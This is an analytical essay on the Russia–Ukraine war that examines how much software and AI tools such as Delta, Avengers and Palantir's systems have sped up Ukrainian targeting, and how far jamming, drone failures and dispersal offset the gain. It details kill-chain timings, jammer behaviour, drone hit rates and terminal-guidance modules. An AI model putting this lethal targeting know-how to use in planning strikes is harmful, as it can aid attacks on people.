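# What the Russia–Ukraine War Shows About AI-Enabled Decision Speed

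## What is decision speed in war, and what would make it decisive?

Decision speed is how quickly a force gets from detecting a target to ordering a strike on it. It is one part of the kill chain, which runs from first detection to checking the result of the strike, and it excludes the weapon's travel time. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, which began in 2014 and became full-scale with Russia's invasion in February 2022, both armies now look for targets largely with drones, share what they find on digital maps, and have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out soldiers and vehicles in the video. Some Ukrainian officials and Western analysts hold that the faster side wins. That may well be right, but "wins" can mean hitting one truck or ending the war, and it is much easier to find evidence on whether speed helps with the first than with the second.

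### The war up to December 2026

The front moved quickly in 2022. Russian columns drove on Kyiv, failed to take it and turned to the Donbas, the industrial east. By November, Ukraine had retaken large areas around Kharkiv and Kherson. Ukraine's offensive in the summer of 2023, through Robotyne towards Tokmak, failed to break the Russian lines. Two years of attrition followed, with each side trying to destroy people and equipment faster than the other could replace them. Russia took about 3,604 sq km in 2024 and 4,831 sq km in 2025, less than 1 per cent of Ukraine each year, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported by the Ukrainian state outlet UNITED24 Media. The advance then slowed. *A Turning Point in Ukraine* (Froman, 2026) gives 9.76 sq km a day for the first four months of 2025 and 4.6 for the same months of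 2026, with Russian casualties reportedly exceeding recruitment in every month since December 2025.

By autumn Russia was losing ground in some months. *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* (Cole, 2026) reported an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington group that maps the front daily. ISW judged that Russian forces lost more than they consolidated in October, for the second month running, and that they "have lost the initiative and their offensive capabilities in much of the theater". Estimates for November differ. ISW found a net Russian gain of under 20 sq km, according to an Al Jazeera report carried in Dominican Republic Post, *Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine* (2026). The Ukrainian article *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* (Костенко, 2026) put Ukraine's recoveries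 at 88 sq km and called November the fourth month of 2026 with a net Russian loss. *Стала известна площадь взятых армией России под контроль территорий в ноябре* (2026), from the Russian outlet Lenta.ru, relayed a retired Luhansk separatist militia officer's claim that Russia took about 300 sq km.

The detailed picture was similar in the week to 30 November. In *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, Jomini of the West (2026) measured a net Russian loss of 7.31 sq km in the Donbas, the sixth weekly net loss in a row, but also found Russian gains along the main line of attack and no Ukrainian gains.

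No general ceasefire is in force. American-brokered talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November ended without a breakthrough, and nobody has set a date for the next round (Fenbert, 2026, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*). President Volodymyr Zelensky has said that Ukraine is ready to stop on the current line, which he called a "very big compromise" (Culverwell, 2026, *Ukraine ready for ceasefire along current front line, Zelensky says*). According to the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, Vladimir Putin has all but guaranteed a Ukrainian collapse this winter. Ratcliffe thinks failure would force Putin to consider diplomatic options that he now rejects (Culverwell, 2026, *Putin could turn to diplomacy if Russia's winter offensive fails*).

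### The kill chain

Armies cut up the kill chain in different ways. A seven-step version covers most of what happens in Ukraine.

| Step | What happens | What software can shorten | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A camera, a radio receiver or a person picks something up | Flagging movement in video that nobody is watching closely | Getting a sensor overhead; cloud, fog, foliage |
| Identify | An operator works out what it is and whose | Comparing the image with known vehicles and friendly positions | A poor picture or a good decoy |
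| Locate | The operator fixes its coordinates | Nearly all of the work | Errors in the drone's own position |
| Decide | A commander orders a strike or declines to | Waiting for reports to climb a chain of radio calls | Judgement about civilians, friendly troops and priorities |
| Assign a weapon | The command post picks a crew | Finding out who is free and in range | A crew with nothing left to fire |
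| Deliver | The shell or drone travels to the target | Very little, beyond a better route | Distance, airspeed, wind |
| Assess | Someone checks the result | Passing the footage to the next crew | Keeping a drone in sight of the target |

*Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) describes a strike seen from an underground command post on the eastern front. On a screen of live drone video, a frame flashed red around a Russian soldier sprinting along a tree line. A duty officer logged the soldier's coordinates, and a marker appeared on Delta, Ukraine's shared digital battle map, where every unit nearby could see it. Within minutes three attack drones were in the air. The first one missed, so the officer sent the strike location and the video to drone teams from two other units. Software helped a good deal, especially in locating the soldier and alerting every nearby unit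 at once, but it did not make the drones fly faster or make the first one hit.

A strike takes at least as long as the weapon's flight to the target, however fast the steps before launch are. Suppose a strike takes 20 minutes, with 14 before launch and six in flight, which is how long a drone at 100 km/h takes to fly 10 km. Making the steps before launch ten times faster cuts the total to 7.4 minutes, so the whole strike is only about 2.7 times faster. A force can also shorten the flight by keeping armed drones in the air close to the front. From 1 km away, the same drone arrives in 36 seconds. But this takes more drones and crews, and an observer who only timed the strikes could easily credit the software with time that the extra drones had saved.

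Weather and supply also limit precision strikes, and better decision-making would do little about either. In *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026) report that low cloud hampered the guidance of the Krasnopol, a Russian laser-guided shell. Its range is 25 km at most, and Russian crews who brought their guns close enough to use it risked return fire. In 2022 Russian forces fired an Iskander ballistic missile at a single howitzer, which suggests to Kaushal and Cranny-Evans that few other precision weapons were available.

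### Why minutes matter

A battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps told Méheut and Konovalova that at least 20 minutes used to pass between a unit's report of an enemy position and the first artillery round, and that it now takes three to five. A vehicle moving at 30 km/h covers 10 km in 20 minutes and 2 km in four minutes, the midpoint of the new range. A soldier walking at 5 km/h covers about 1.7 km in 20 minutes and 0.3 km in four.

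If nobody is watching the target in the meantime, the area where it could be grows with the square of the delay. A circle of 10 km radius covers about 314 sq km and one of 2 km radius about 13, so cutting the delay to a fifth cuts the area to search to a twenty-fifth. Real trucks keep to roads, which reduces the advantage towards a factor of five. Either way the difference is large, which fits what Yaroslav Honchar, a co-founder of the volunteer group that built Delta, remembers of the fighting after 2014, when the target had often vanished by the time a chain of radio calls reached the artillery.

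The calculation changes if a drone stays overhead, because the crew can follow a target that drives away. The target then escapes only if it reaches cover before the weapon hits it. Russian crews work this way with the Lancet, a small munition that can circle for about 40 minutes before it dives. A reconnaissance drone with four hours' endurance keeps the target in view until the Lancet arrives. A soldier running at 10 km/h crosses 300 metres of open field in under two minutes, too quickly for either a 20-minute or a four-minute chain, while a howitzer that sits in the same pit all afternoon is vulnerable to both. Cutting the chain from 20 minutes to four helps against targets exposed for longer than four minutes but less than 20, such as a truck unloading or a gun crew that fires a few rounds and moves. The argument depends heavily on how many targets in Ukraine are like that, which surely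 changes as each side learns to hide.

An army that is slow to fire on the targets it detects can still kill very large numbers of soldiers if the enemy stays put. Some Ukrainian soldiers recalled that in the spring of 2022, Russian forces took close to three hours to fire on a target after detecting it. Yet by June, according to Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, Russian artillery was killing up to 100 Ukrainian soldiers a day and wounding up to 500. Russia had plenty of shells, and Ukraine's forces, which were full of new recruits, were mostly concentrated targets.

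### The claim, and three meanings of "decisive"

Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told Méheut and Konovalova, "The faster your kill chain, the more likely you're to win." Danylo Tsvok, who heads the AI centre at Ukraine's defence ministry, told them that "the side that can make decisions faster will have the advantage in the war."

These claims are similar but not the same. Bondar's covers the whole chain, including flight time, and concerns the odds of winning, though she doesn't say winning what. Tsvok's covers only decisions and promises an advantage, which a side can hold for years without winning. He also has a stake in the claim through his product SPECTR, an AI assistant for commanders. Bondar goes further in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), which she wrote with Matt Mande according to Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026).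 The brief treats the AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system in its own right and predicts in its subtitle that software, not drones, "will decide the next war". This war can provide evidence for that forecast about a future one, but not proof.

The idea goes back to the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, and other theorists expected precision weapons and constant surveillance to break armies up into small, scattered units. They called the combination of real-time targeting and long-range fire the "reconnaissance-strike complex", and used "reconnaissance-fire complex" for a shorter-range version aimed at targets near the front.

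Speed can decide an engagement, a campaign or a war, and people who argue about it often conflate the three. To show that it decides engagements, a researcher would want time-stamped records from the same units before and after they adopted the software, showing when they detected each target, when they gave the order, when the weapon arrived and whether it hit. The number of drones per unit would have to stay roughly constant. Similar records exist. An officer showed Méheut and Konovalova the Delta entry for a Russian howitzer, which listed the date of the first sighting, the number of attacks on it and the units that made them. Ukraine's ministry could probably run the comparison.

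A change in a campaign shows up over months and across whole sectors, in territory gained or lost, in losses relative to replacements, and in whether an army can still gather a force large enough to break through. *Les pertes de l'armée russe ont doublé en un an* (Saillofest, 2026) finds that from January 2025 to November 2026, Russia tended to gain less territory in months when its losses were higher. That correlation would appear whether the cause was faster targeting, more drones or worse infantry, so the claim about speed needs evidence that can distinguish between them. Better strikes also don't automatically change the outcome of a campaign. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans find that Russia has become much better at precision strike since 2022 but still struggles to turn it into "decisive operational breakthroughs".

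Fast targeting would settle the war if it did much to make one government give up its main aims or leave it unable to continue fighting. Showing this would require the terms of a settlement and some account of why leaders accepted them, and neither exists as of December 2026. Ratcliffe's remark about the winter is a guess about how Putin would respond to failure, and Ratcliffe's government is running the talks.

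### What the sources can show

Much of the best detail comes from researchers who talk to soldiers. Watling and Reynolds did the fieldwork for *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, another RUSI study, in November 2024 and January 2025. They visited two air assault brigades, a marine, a mechanised and a jaeger (light infantry) brigade, and some assault units, and call the result "not an academic study but a series of field notes". Such notes are very good evidence of how a procedure works and where it breaks down, but they don't show how often it breaks down across an army, and the brigades were all on one side. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans had fewer interviews, with four outside specialists and two serving Ukrainians, and supplemented them with Russian military writing, strike videos and public datasets. One of those datasets, a pro-Russian website's tally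 of 777 Lancet strikes in 2023, is useful for the trend over the year but weak evidence of how often the weapon works, since strikes that nobody films or publishes can go uncounted.

Ministry counts, by contrast, cover the whole front and come out on a regular schedule, but they come from a party to the war. Ukraine's defence ministry reported 68,104 Russian personnel losses for November 2026, the highest monthly figure in its series. Al Jazeera described these as soldiers killed or seriously wounded and said it could not verify casualty claims by either side. According to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November* (2026), the total may also include others removed from combat, and the ministry doesn't report deaths separately. If the counting rules stayed the same, a steep rise in such a series probably reflects a real increase in losses, but the totals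 are much less certain.

Small net changes in territory are hard to measure reliably, even though territory seems easier to check because outsiders can compare maps with footage. ISW reported that in November a Russian presence, including infiltrators, spread across 232 sq km and Ukrainian forces cleared an estimated 214 sq km. The difference of 18 sq km is apparently the source of the "under 20" figure. A 10% error in either number would be enough to turn the Russian gain into a loss.

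Reporters at the front can see things that no dataset records, such as a drone that missed, but their figures change when they are retold. The Khartiia officer was describing how long one unit's artillery took to fire its first round after a position was reported. The same day, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* presented the officer's figure as Delta's effect on the time from detecting a target to striking it, and the headline applied it to drones.

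Claims from companies and the trade press need the most care. *D1 Tech Summit* (2026), by the defence-market consultancy Forecast International, names drones and, "more crucially", the software that connects them as a major obstacle to Russia's war of attrition. The judgement may be sound, but it comes from a write-up of an industry event. A manufacturer's statement is decent evidence that a product exists and of its intended use, but a manufacturer's hit rate means little without the number of launches, the weather and the jamming on the day.

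## How much faster did software and AI make Ukrainian targeting?

The most useful figure comes from the Khartiia officer, who said targeting time fell from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. A deputy defence minister has claimed a much larger reduction, from three days to two minutes. Both claims can be true because they cover different things, but neither is much help in judging how much AI contributed. Most of the minutes saved seem to have come from putting scouts, commanders and drone crews on the same map and letting them coordinate directly.

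### From a volunteers' map to the whole army

Aerorozvidka, the volunteer group that Honchar co-founded, was experimenting with reconnaissance drones in 2014 and began work on Delta in 2016, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's slow-moving plan to link the data of all its forces). The first version was a digital map that showed enemy positions to soldiers in the Donbas. Honchar told Méheut and Konovalova that NATO financed the work, but that most of the army kept using paper maps and radios for years.

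In early 2022 Honchar worked from a headquarters in nearly encircled Kyiv, plotting Russian columns on Delta partly from the tips of civilians who had seen tanks pass their houses. Ukrainian troops were hitting the weak points within days, according to this co-founder's recollection of his own software. Delta spread quickly afterwards. The defence ministry took it over in 2023, and Ukraine's military and security agencies had officially adopted it by August 2024. On 6 August 2025 Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, said he had signed a decree introducing it at all levels of the armed forces, according to Rozouvan's *Ukraine's Delta system to become ‘only source for data transfers’ across AFU*.

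Rozouvan could not establish when the armed forces would finish switching to Delta after the decree, and many soldiers still used Kropyva, a separate mapping program that first became popular with the artillery. But by November 2025 the ministry put active use of Delta at about 90 per cent of combat units, and NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026) reports more than 200,000 users. Delta stores its data on servers abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles, so units need an internet connection to use it, which at the front is usually Starlink.

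### One target, from video to record

James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the American command that assists Ukraine, has described the process for the Modern War Institute at West Point. An operator selects thirty live feeds by unit and area from a much larger pool and watches them in Vezha, Delta's video module. When Avengers, the ministry's image-recognition program, detects a probable vehicle in video from another unit's drone, an alert flashes beside that feed. The operator checks the video, classifies the object only as specifically as the picture allows (such as "howitzer" or "unknown") and publishes it to the map. The marker includes coordinates, a time, an image and the name or handle of whoever reported it, so a strike crew can ask that person over secure chat whether the vehicle is still moving.

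Someone then has to choose a weapon. Target Hub, a newer module, shows which friendly units are available to hit the target, and a commander sends the order to one of them. The Ukrainian corps that tested it compared it to a taxi app, in a statement quoted in Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes*. The module also keeps two units from using drones on the same target.

A shared record is probably most valuable after a miss like the one Méheut and Konovalova watched, because the next drone teams don't have to search for the target again. It also helps with targets that stay in place for weeks, since a newly arrived unit can see whether a howitzer is already disabled and which tactics have failed against it. The regiment's commander said Delta once revealed a hidden Russian artillery crew by combining scattered sightings that meant little individually.

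Andreasen contrasts this with the usual American procedure, in which a report goes up to an intelligence section that validates it and a headquarters that ranks it, and then a fires cell picks a weapon and sends the task back down. On Delta, an analyst can refine the identification while a strike crew checks its range and an electronic warfare team adds what it has heard. If four such checks take three minutes each, doing them at the same time cuts the total from 12 minutes to three. But the speed also depends on who may give the order. Andreasen says Ukrainian practice lets the commander who owns the area engage a valid target without asking a distant headquarters. An army that bought Delta but still required a distant headquarters to approve strikes would lose much of the benefit. Andreasen wants the US Army to license Delta, so the article is partly a sales pitch, but it draws on firsthand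 observation of parts of the process.

### When the clock starts and stops

Four published accounts give targeting times from before the change, and some also give times from after it. Two are the Khartiia officer's and the 8th Corps'. *What is the kill chain*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, provides another baseline. The largest claim comes from Yurii Myronenko, the deputy defence minister for innovation, whom Business Insider interviewed for *Ukraine's Digital Battle Mgmt Tool Can Spot, Target, Strike In 2 Minutes* (Epstein, 2025).

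| Account | Clock starts | Clock stops | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khartiia officer | A unit reports an enemy position | The first artillery round leaves the gun | At least 20 minutes | 3–5 minutes |
| Ministry of Defence | An observer detects a target | A unit opens fire | 15–20 minutes or longer | Not given |
| Myronenko | Someone detects a target | The data go out for a strike | Up to 72 hours | About 2 minutes |
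| 8th Corps | A scout detects a target | Before: a decision comes back. After: the strike | Up to 3 days | "Minutes" |

The Khartiia figure is a gain of between four and seven times and Myronenko's is 2,160 times, but the two seem to describe different processes. According to the 8th Corps, a scout used to write a target report, pass it up the chain of command and wait for a decision, sometimes for three days. A battery supporting troops a few kilometres away would have been useless if it had worked that way. The 72 hours therefore look like the worst case for targets that needed a higher headquarters' approval, while the 20 minutes describe ordinary artillery support.

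Myronenko's timing also ends before a weapon is fired. Epstein writes at the start of his article that Ukrainian forces can frequently spot, target and strike within two minutes, but later gives three minutes as the minimum for a small first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers through its onboard camera, to launch and reach a target. With two minutes for the data, the total is five minutes at best. A howitzer can fire within a few minutes of the order if its crew is ready. Long-range drones and missiles can take from 30 minutes to several hours to plan and prepare for launch, so saving a few minutes on the map hardly matters for them.

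The Khartiia officer's account is therefore the better measure, since it ends with a shot, and the ministry's baseline of 15 to 20 minutes roughly agrees with it. It is still one officer's estimate, with no date for the slower period. It also concerns artillery, and gunners were the early users of Kropyva, so Delta may not explain all of the speedup.

Ukraine has also saved time by letting satellite images from the American company Vantor skip a central review in Kyiv that could take hours or days. The images now reach a soldier's device in as little as 15 minutes, UNITED24 Media reported, citing a Wall Street Journal article. A drone team used them to spot fresh tyre tracks at a former farm building, which turned out to be a Russian ammunition depot, and destroyed it. Software that compares old and new images helped the team find the depot, but the images arrived sooner because they skipped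 the review.

### What AI adds

Avengers is the part of Delta that clearly uses AI. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said in 2025 that Avengers could identify 70 per cent of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams and detect a single item in 2.2 seconds, which is about 1 per cent of a chain lasting three to five minutes. A person looking at the right screen might well spot a moving truck almost as fast, so the AI can't account for much of the fall from 20 minutes. The Khartiia officer also starts timing only when a unit reports a position, after the target has been detected.

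Avengers can watch the feeds that nobody is looking at. The ministry says that AI saves analysts up to 90 per cent of the time they spend searching images and video for signs of the enemy. An analyst who needed an hour to find a gun in a day's footage would then need as little as six minutes. That would be a large saving, but every time in the table is measured from a later point. The result would be more targets found, including some that people would have missed altogether, rather than a shorter time from report to shot.

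The 70 per cent figure is hard to interpret. In October 2025, when detection at night was still in development, Shmyhal called it "accuracy" in a statement carried by Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025). In August 2026, the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* gave it as 70 per cent of "all enemy targets", by day and night. If the program now detects infantry in the dark as well as it used to detect tanks in daylight, it has improved considerably even though the figure is the same. However, the share of targets a program finds is different from the share of its alerts that are correct. A program that found 70 of 100 vehicles and raised 700 false alarms would score 70 per cent on the first measure and about 9 per cent on the second. The August statement gives no false-alarm rate, and DroneXL (2026) points out that nobody outside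 the system has audited the figures. A deputy commander-in-chief, quoted in Ukrinform's *Deputy commander-in-chief of AFU* (2026), said that current systems remove up to half of the false targets in sensor data, which leaves at least half for people to deal with.

The AI may also cover only a small share of drone video. The ministry says that Avengers processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month, and that Delta carries more than 75,000 streams a day, or about 2.25 million a month. If "stream" means the same thing in both statements, Avengers processes only about one in twenty.

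Officials often mention other modules alongside Avengers, but these have less to do with AI or are not yet in regular use. Mission Control is a scheduling and reporting tool. Drone crews enter when and where they will fly, which keeps them from jamming each other or competing for the same radio frequency. Since early 2026 the tool has also replaced two paper reporting forms. SPECTR, the chatbot from Tsvok's centre, can answer questions from the data in Delta, but in August 2026 commanders had yet to test it in planning attacks. The assistant available to every Delta user is a help desk, according to *AI assistant for DELTA is now available to all users*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. It explains how to build a route on the map, and it has cut requests to the support team by about 27 per cent.

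Marichka, an AI system that the armed forces' Central Research Institute presented on 22 July 2026, is meant to speed up the planning of combat actions such as assaults, not orders to strike individual targets such as trucks. Brigade and higher headquarters now need six to 12 hours to decide on a combat action, according to the institute's head, Yuriy Kliat, as reported in hromadske's *Ukrainian military unveils its own AI system, Marichka* (2026). Marichka is meant to analyse the situation and suggest courses of action within minutes, but this is still a target because the system is in development, according to Sereda's *The ‘Marichka’ AI system will reduce the time taken to make decisions*.

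People still decide at two points in an ordinary strike, when an operator confirms what the software has flagged and when a commander orders the attack. The ministry describes this as its rule. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise found that AI helps with single functions and typically does not find, select and engage a target by itself. There are exceptions, or soon will be. Tsvok said in LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026) that a gun turret could fire on its own where the enemy comes from a known direction and no friendly troops are near. In its August statement, the ministry also names two of the most common uses for models trained on its battlefield data. One is terminal guidance, which steers a drone over the last stretch to a target an operator has chosen. In the other, an unmanned system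 enters an area, detects a target autonomously and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The ministry doesn't specify whether that means reporting back or attacking.

No official estimate exists of how much time AI has saved across the whole chain. When LB.ua asked Tsvok in June 2026 how the centre would measure it, he said they were still working on that with the units. In April, he had told AP (2026) that AI was already helping Ukraine hold territory, though full integration across the battlefield might be several years away. He may be right about the territory, but the centre did not yet have the data to support that claim.

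### Palantir

Palantir, an American data-analysis company, has worked with Ukraine since its chief executive, Alex Karp, visited Kyiv in June 2022. In May 2026, Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said this work had led to a system for analysing Russian air strikes, AI for processing intelligence, and the use of AI in planning strikes deep inside Russia (LB.ua, 2026).

A CNN correspondent visited a military intelligence unit that uses Palantir's software to plan long-range drone attacks. RBC-Ukraine's summary, *Ukraine's intelligence uses Palantir AI to strike deep behind Russian lines* (2026), relays the claim that the PRISMA system can process more than a thousand targets at once. It also describes the AI as "controlling" thousands of drones, which is a much stronger claim than saying it helps officers plan attacks.

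The Dataroom is a separate project that Palantir and Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence technology cluster, created so that Ukrainian companies can securely train and test algorithms on military data, according to Gosselin-Malo (2026), in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*. Its first purpose is to help interceptor drones recognise and destroy Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches in large numbers. Over 100 companies are training more than 80 models there, according to razomua.media's *Palantir in Kyiv*. The project could matter a great deal for air defence, but it has little bearing on how long front-line units take to hit ground targets such as trucks.

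Karp has made the much stronger claim that Palantir's software is "responsible for the majority of targeting in Ukraine", but razomua.media notes that the claim has little independent verification. It is also hard to reconcile with Delta's role. Shmyhal said in August 2025 that Ukrainian forces were using Delta to destroy more than 2,000 targets a day, and the uses that Fedorov listed for Palantir are mostly away from the front line. The phrase "AI-powered kill chain", quoted in The Insider's *General AI* (2026), is Palantir's own description of its Gotham platform.

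Ukraine apparently wants a domestic alternative to Palantir. *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack* (Amir, 2026) reports that Marichka is aimed at the one layer of Ukraine's military software that Palantir still owns. But Marichka is still in development, so it can't yet replace the system officers already use to plan strikes, and Ukraine's relationship with Palantir was still growing in 2026. Zelensky met Karp in May, and in September a former Ukrainian defence minister launched a military technology firm with Karp's backing, as reported in Semafor's *Ukrainian ex-defense minister launches Palantir-backed military tech firm* (2026).

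### The count of hits

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence prefers to cite the number of hits that units record in DELTA as evidence that the system works. The number rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June, according to the ministry's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026). It includes confirmed drone strikes on Russian personnel, vehicles, weapons and shelters, as well as Russian drones that Ukrainian units shot down. The total therefore combines downed quadcopters with hits on tanks, and a hit does not necessarily mean that the target was killed or destroyed.

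An 89 per cent rise in five months could therefore have many causes besides faster targeting. Ukraine may have had more drones to launch, or Russia may have sent more drones for Ukraine to shoot down. June days are about twice as long as January days in Ukraine, which gives crews with daylight cameras more time to hunt. Some units may also have moved to digital reporting in those months, as Mission Control replaced the paper forms. The published totals contain no times, so they can't separate these explanations.

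The published figures are also not quite consistent. The ministry says that Delta collected 820,000 reports on the results of engagements over the past year, almost 240,000 of them on personnel. But if the monthly count of hits rose steadily, as the ministry also says, there must have been at least 729,000 from January to June, and Euromaidan Press reported another 130,000 over two months in 2025. The total for those eight months is higher than the number of reports for the whole year. Perhaps one report can cover several hits, or the two series are counted differently.

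Units also have a stake in the hit count because it comes from ePoints, a bonus scheme that confirms drone strikes and rewards the teams with the best results. By October 2025 the ministry had added incentives for reconnaissance units that report targets more than 20 km beyond the line of contact. Ukraine's security service publicised its Alfa unit's fifth month at the top of the ranking (SSU, 2026). These rewards probably make the records more complete, because a crew that doesn't log a hit gets nothing for it. They also give crews a motive to claim doubtful hits and to prefer targets that are easy to confirm on video. Confirmation should catch many of the doubtful claims, but the ministry does the confirming itself.

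## How far did jamming, dispersal and Russian imitation offset the gain?

A drone crew can lose about as many minutes to failed flights as a shared map saves. Ukraine's artillery has kept more of the time saved, though its gunners now often have to wait for Russian drones to leave before they fire. *Ukraine at War* (Watling and Reynolds, 2022) found that four months into the full-scale invasion, Russian electronic warfare (EW) was already preventing Ukraine from finding and striking Russia's artillery fast enough to destroy it. EW means jamming, deceiving or locating an enemy's radio, navigation and video signals. Russian batteries rarely left a good position then, so Ukrainian commanders often had time to decide, but their drone crews struggled to keep a camera over the guns and locate them exactly.

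### How jamming slows a quick decision

Most drones rely on satellite navigation to determine their position, a control link to receive the pilot's commands and a video link to send back the picture. In June 2022 a Russian field assessment recommended jamming satellite navigation continuously and at full power. A drone that can't determine its position can still film a howitzer, but its crew can't give the artillery accurate coordinates.

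The Shipovnik-Aero, a truck-mounted jammer with a range of 15 km, jams the control link. It needs about 25 seconds to analyse the control frequency of an unfamiliar drone and about two seconds for a familiar one. A drone at 100 km/h flies about 700 metres in 25 seconds, so it is unlikely to get past before the jamming starts. The jammer then blocks the pilot's commands and overrides the drone's positioning, so that its automatic return ends at a spot the Russians have chosen. If the video is jammed, the pilot can't see where to steer, and if it is intercepted, the enemy can see what the drone is about to attack.

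In 2022 many Ukrainian units therefore had to choose between receiving live images and getting the drone back. Watling and Reynolds watched one drone fly a pre-set route over Russian positions without serious interference. The next flew with a command link and came under electronic attack as soon as it approached. Pre-set routes are slower, though, because the crew has to wait for the drone to return, search the images and confirm the coordinates, then launch again if the target was somewhere else. Deciding in one minute helps a commander little if the images took half an hour to arrive.

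A force's own jammers cause delays too. Russian units switched off their navigation jammers before artillery strikes that needed satellite positioning. The commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told CSIS that friendly jamming frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) reports that Ukrainian assault units jam heavily while their infantry advances, which protects the soldiers but makes their own drones hard to use. Units have to coordinate their jamming, sometimes down to the vehicles of a single platoon. Even when a strike order appears on every screen at once, the strike can still have to wait until a neighbouring unit turns off its jammer.

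Russia had very little success in 2022 against Starlink, which most front-line units use to reach Delta. The company that provides a satellite link can break it more easily than Russia can. Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* in November that new speed restrictions on Starshield, the government version of Starlink, had disrupted Ukrainian crews hunting Russian long-range drones. After three days, every mission that used the service had reportedly failed.

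### Drones that miss

In later fieldwork, published in February 2025, Watling and Reynolds found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones missed their targets, yet drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian systems. Both can be true because Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024 and was short of artillery. A weapon's share of enemy losses depends heavily on how many an army has, so the second figure doesn't show that drones work better than guns.

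A Ukrainian fires officer reported that immobilising one tank with FPV drones had taken hours, while five guided shells had knocked out three tanks in two minutes. This is only one officer's experience, but there are good reasons to expect a difference. A shell arrives quickly, carries more explosive than an FPV drone and doesn't need a pilot's radio link all the way to the target. If the officer had been short of guided shells, a faster decision would only have started the hours of drone attacks a little sooner.

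Jamming is one of several reasons FPV missions fail. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite figures that Jakub Jajcay, who fought on Ukraine's side, published in June 2025. About 43 per cent of FPV missions ended in a hit, 31 per cent failed because of jamming and 10 per cent failed because the warhead didn't detonate. If the jammed missions had succeeded as often as the rest, about 62 per cent of all missions would have hit. On that assumption, jamming prevented roughly a third of the potential hits by the force he described, but ordinary faults and mistakes would still have caused failures without it.

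Crews can compensate by launching more drones. If each has a 20 per cent chance of arriving, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. At 40 per cent it is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. This assumes that the drones fail independently, which is doubtful when they all face the same jammer. Suppose the jammer is on half the time and stops every drone, and 60 per cent of drones arrive when it is off. The average arrival rate is then 30 per cent. Three independent launches at that rate would have a 66 per cent chance that at least one drone arrives, but three drones sent together against this jammer have only a 47 per cent chance.

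When a crew launches one drone at a time, each failure delays the strike. A target 10 km away is six minutes' flight at 100 km/h. If 40 per cent of drones arrive, the crew needs an average of 2.5 drones and 15 minutes of flying to get one through. If 20 per cent arrive, it needs five drones and 30 minutes. Compared with a drone that always arrives, that adds nine to 24 minutes. The Khartiia officer's figures imply that Ukrainian artillery saved at least 15 to 17 minutes, so for a single crew at this distance the delay is about as large as the saving. The delay is shorter at closer range, and a unit with several pilots can reduce it by sending drones in parallel.

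A drone that reaches its target may still not destroy it. Watling found that suitably modified Ukrainian armoured vehicles can survive 10 to 15 FPV hits with repairable damage. Ukrainian analysts estimate that drones have destroyed about half as many Russian guns as publicly claimed, because Russian crews recover and repair many damaged guns.

Watling also noticed that Ukrainian drone operators "can see far more targets than they can hit". This is probably the strongest evidence that the gain from faster targeting has been limited. If a unit has 20 targets on its map but only enough working drones to hit five, software that finds another target won't help it hit more. Better information can still help it choose the best five, or hit one that is about to leave. To hit more than five, it needs more ammunition or drones that fail less often.

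### Fibre-optic cable and terminal guidance

A fibre-optic drone unspools a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video, so radio jamming can't cut the link. Russia exploited this technology first. Its fibre-optic drones created new problems for Ukrainian forces from mid-2024, and a year later Ukraine was still racing to match Russian production, according to ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Russian forces can still find and attack Ukrainian pilots who fly drones by cable.

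Terminal guidance lets a drone finish its flight without a link to the pilot, because an onboard computer tracks the target's image once the pilot has locked on. Many Russian vehicles and positions have small jammers with a radius of 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 km/h crosses 300 metres in about 11 seconds, so a pilot who locks on from outside the jammer's range needs the software to work only briefly. In 2025 one Ukrainian company was selling a terminal guidance module for $50 to $100.

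CSIS reported in March 2025 that such guidance raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If that holds, a crew would need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The estimate comes from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, several of whom agreed on it, and not from a published count of launches. The baseline is also unclear. CSIS describes the improvement as "three to four times", which fits a starting rate of 20 per cent but not 10 per cent, from which a rise to 70 per cent would be sevenfold. Skilled pilots in the same study already succeeded 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so they had much less to gain.

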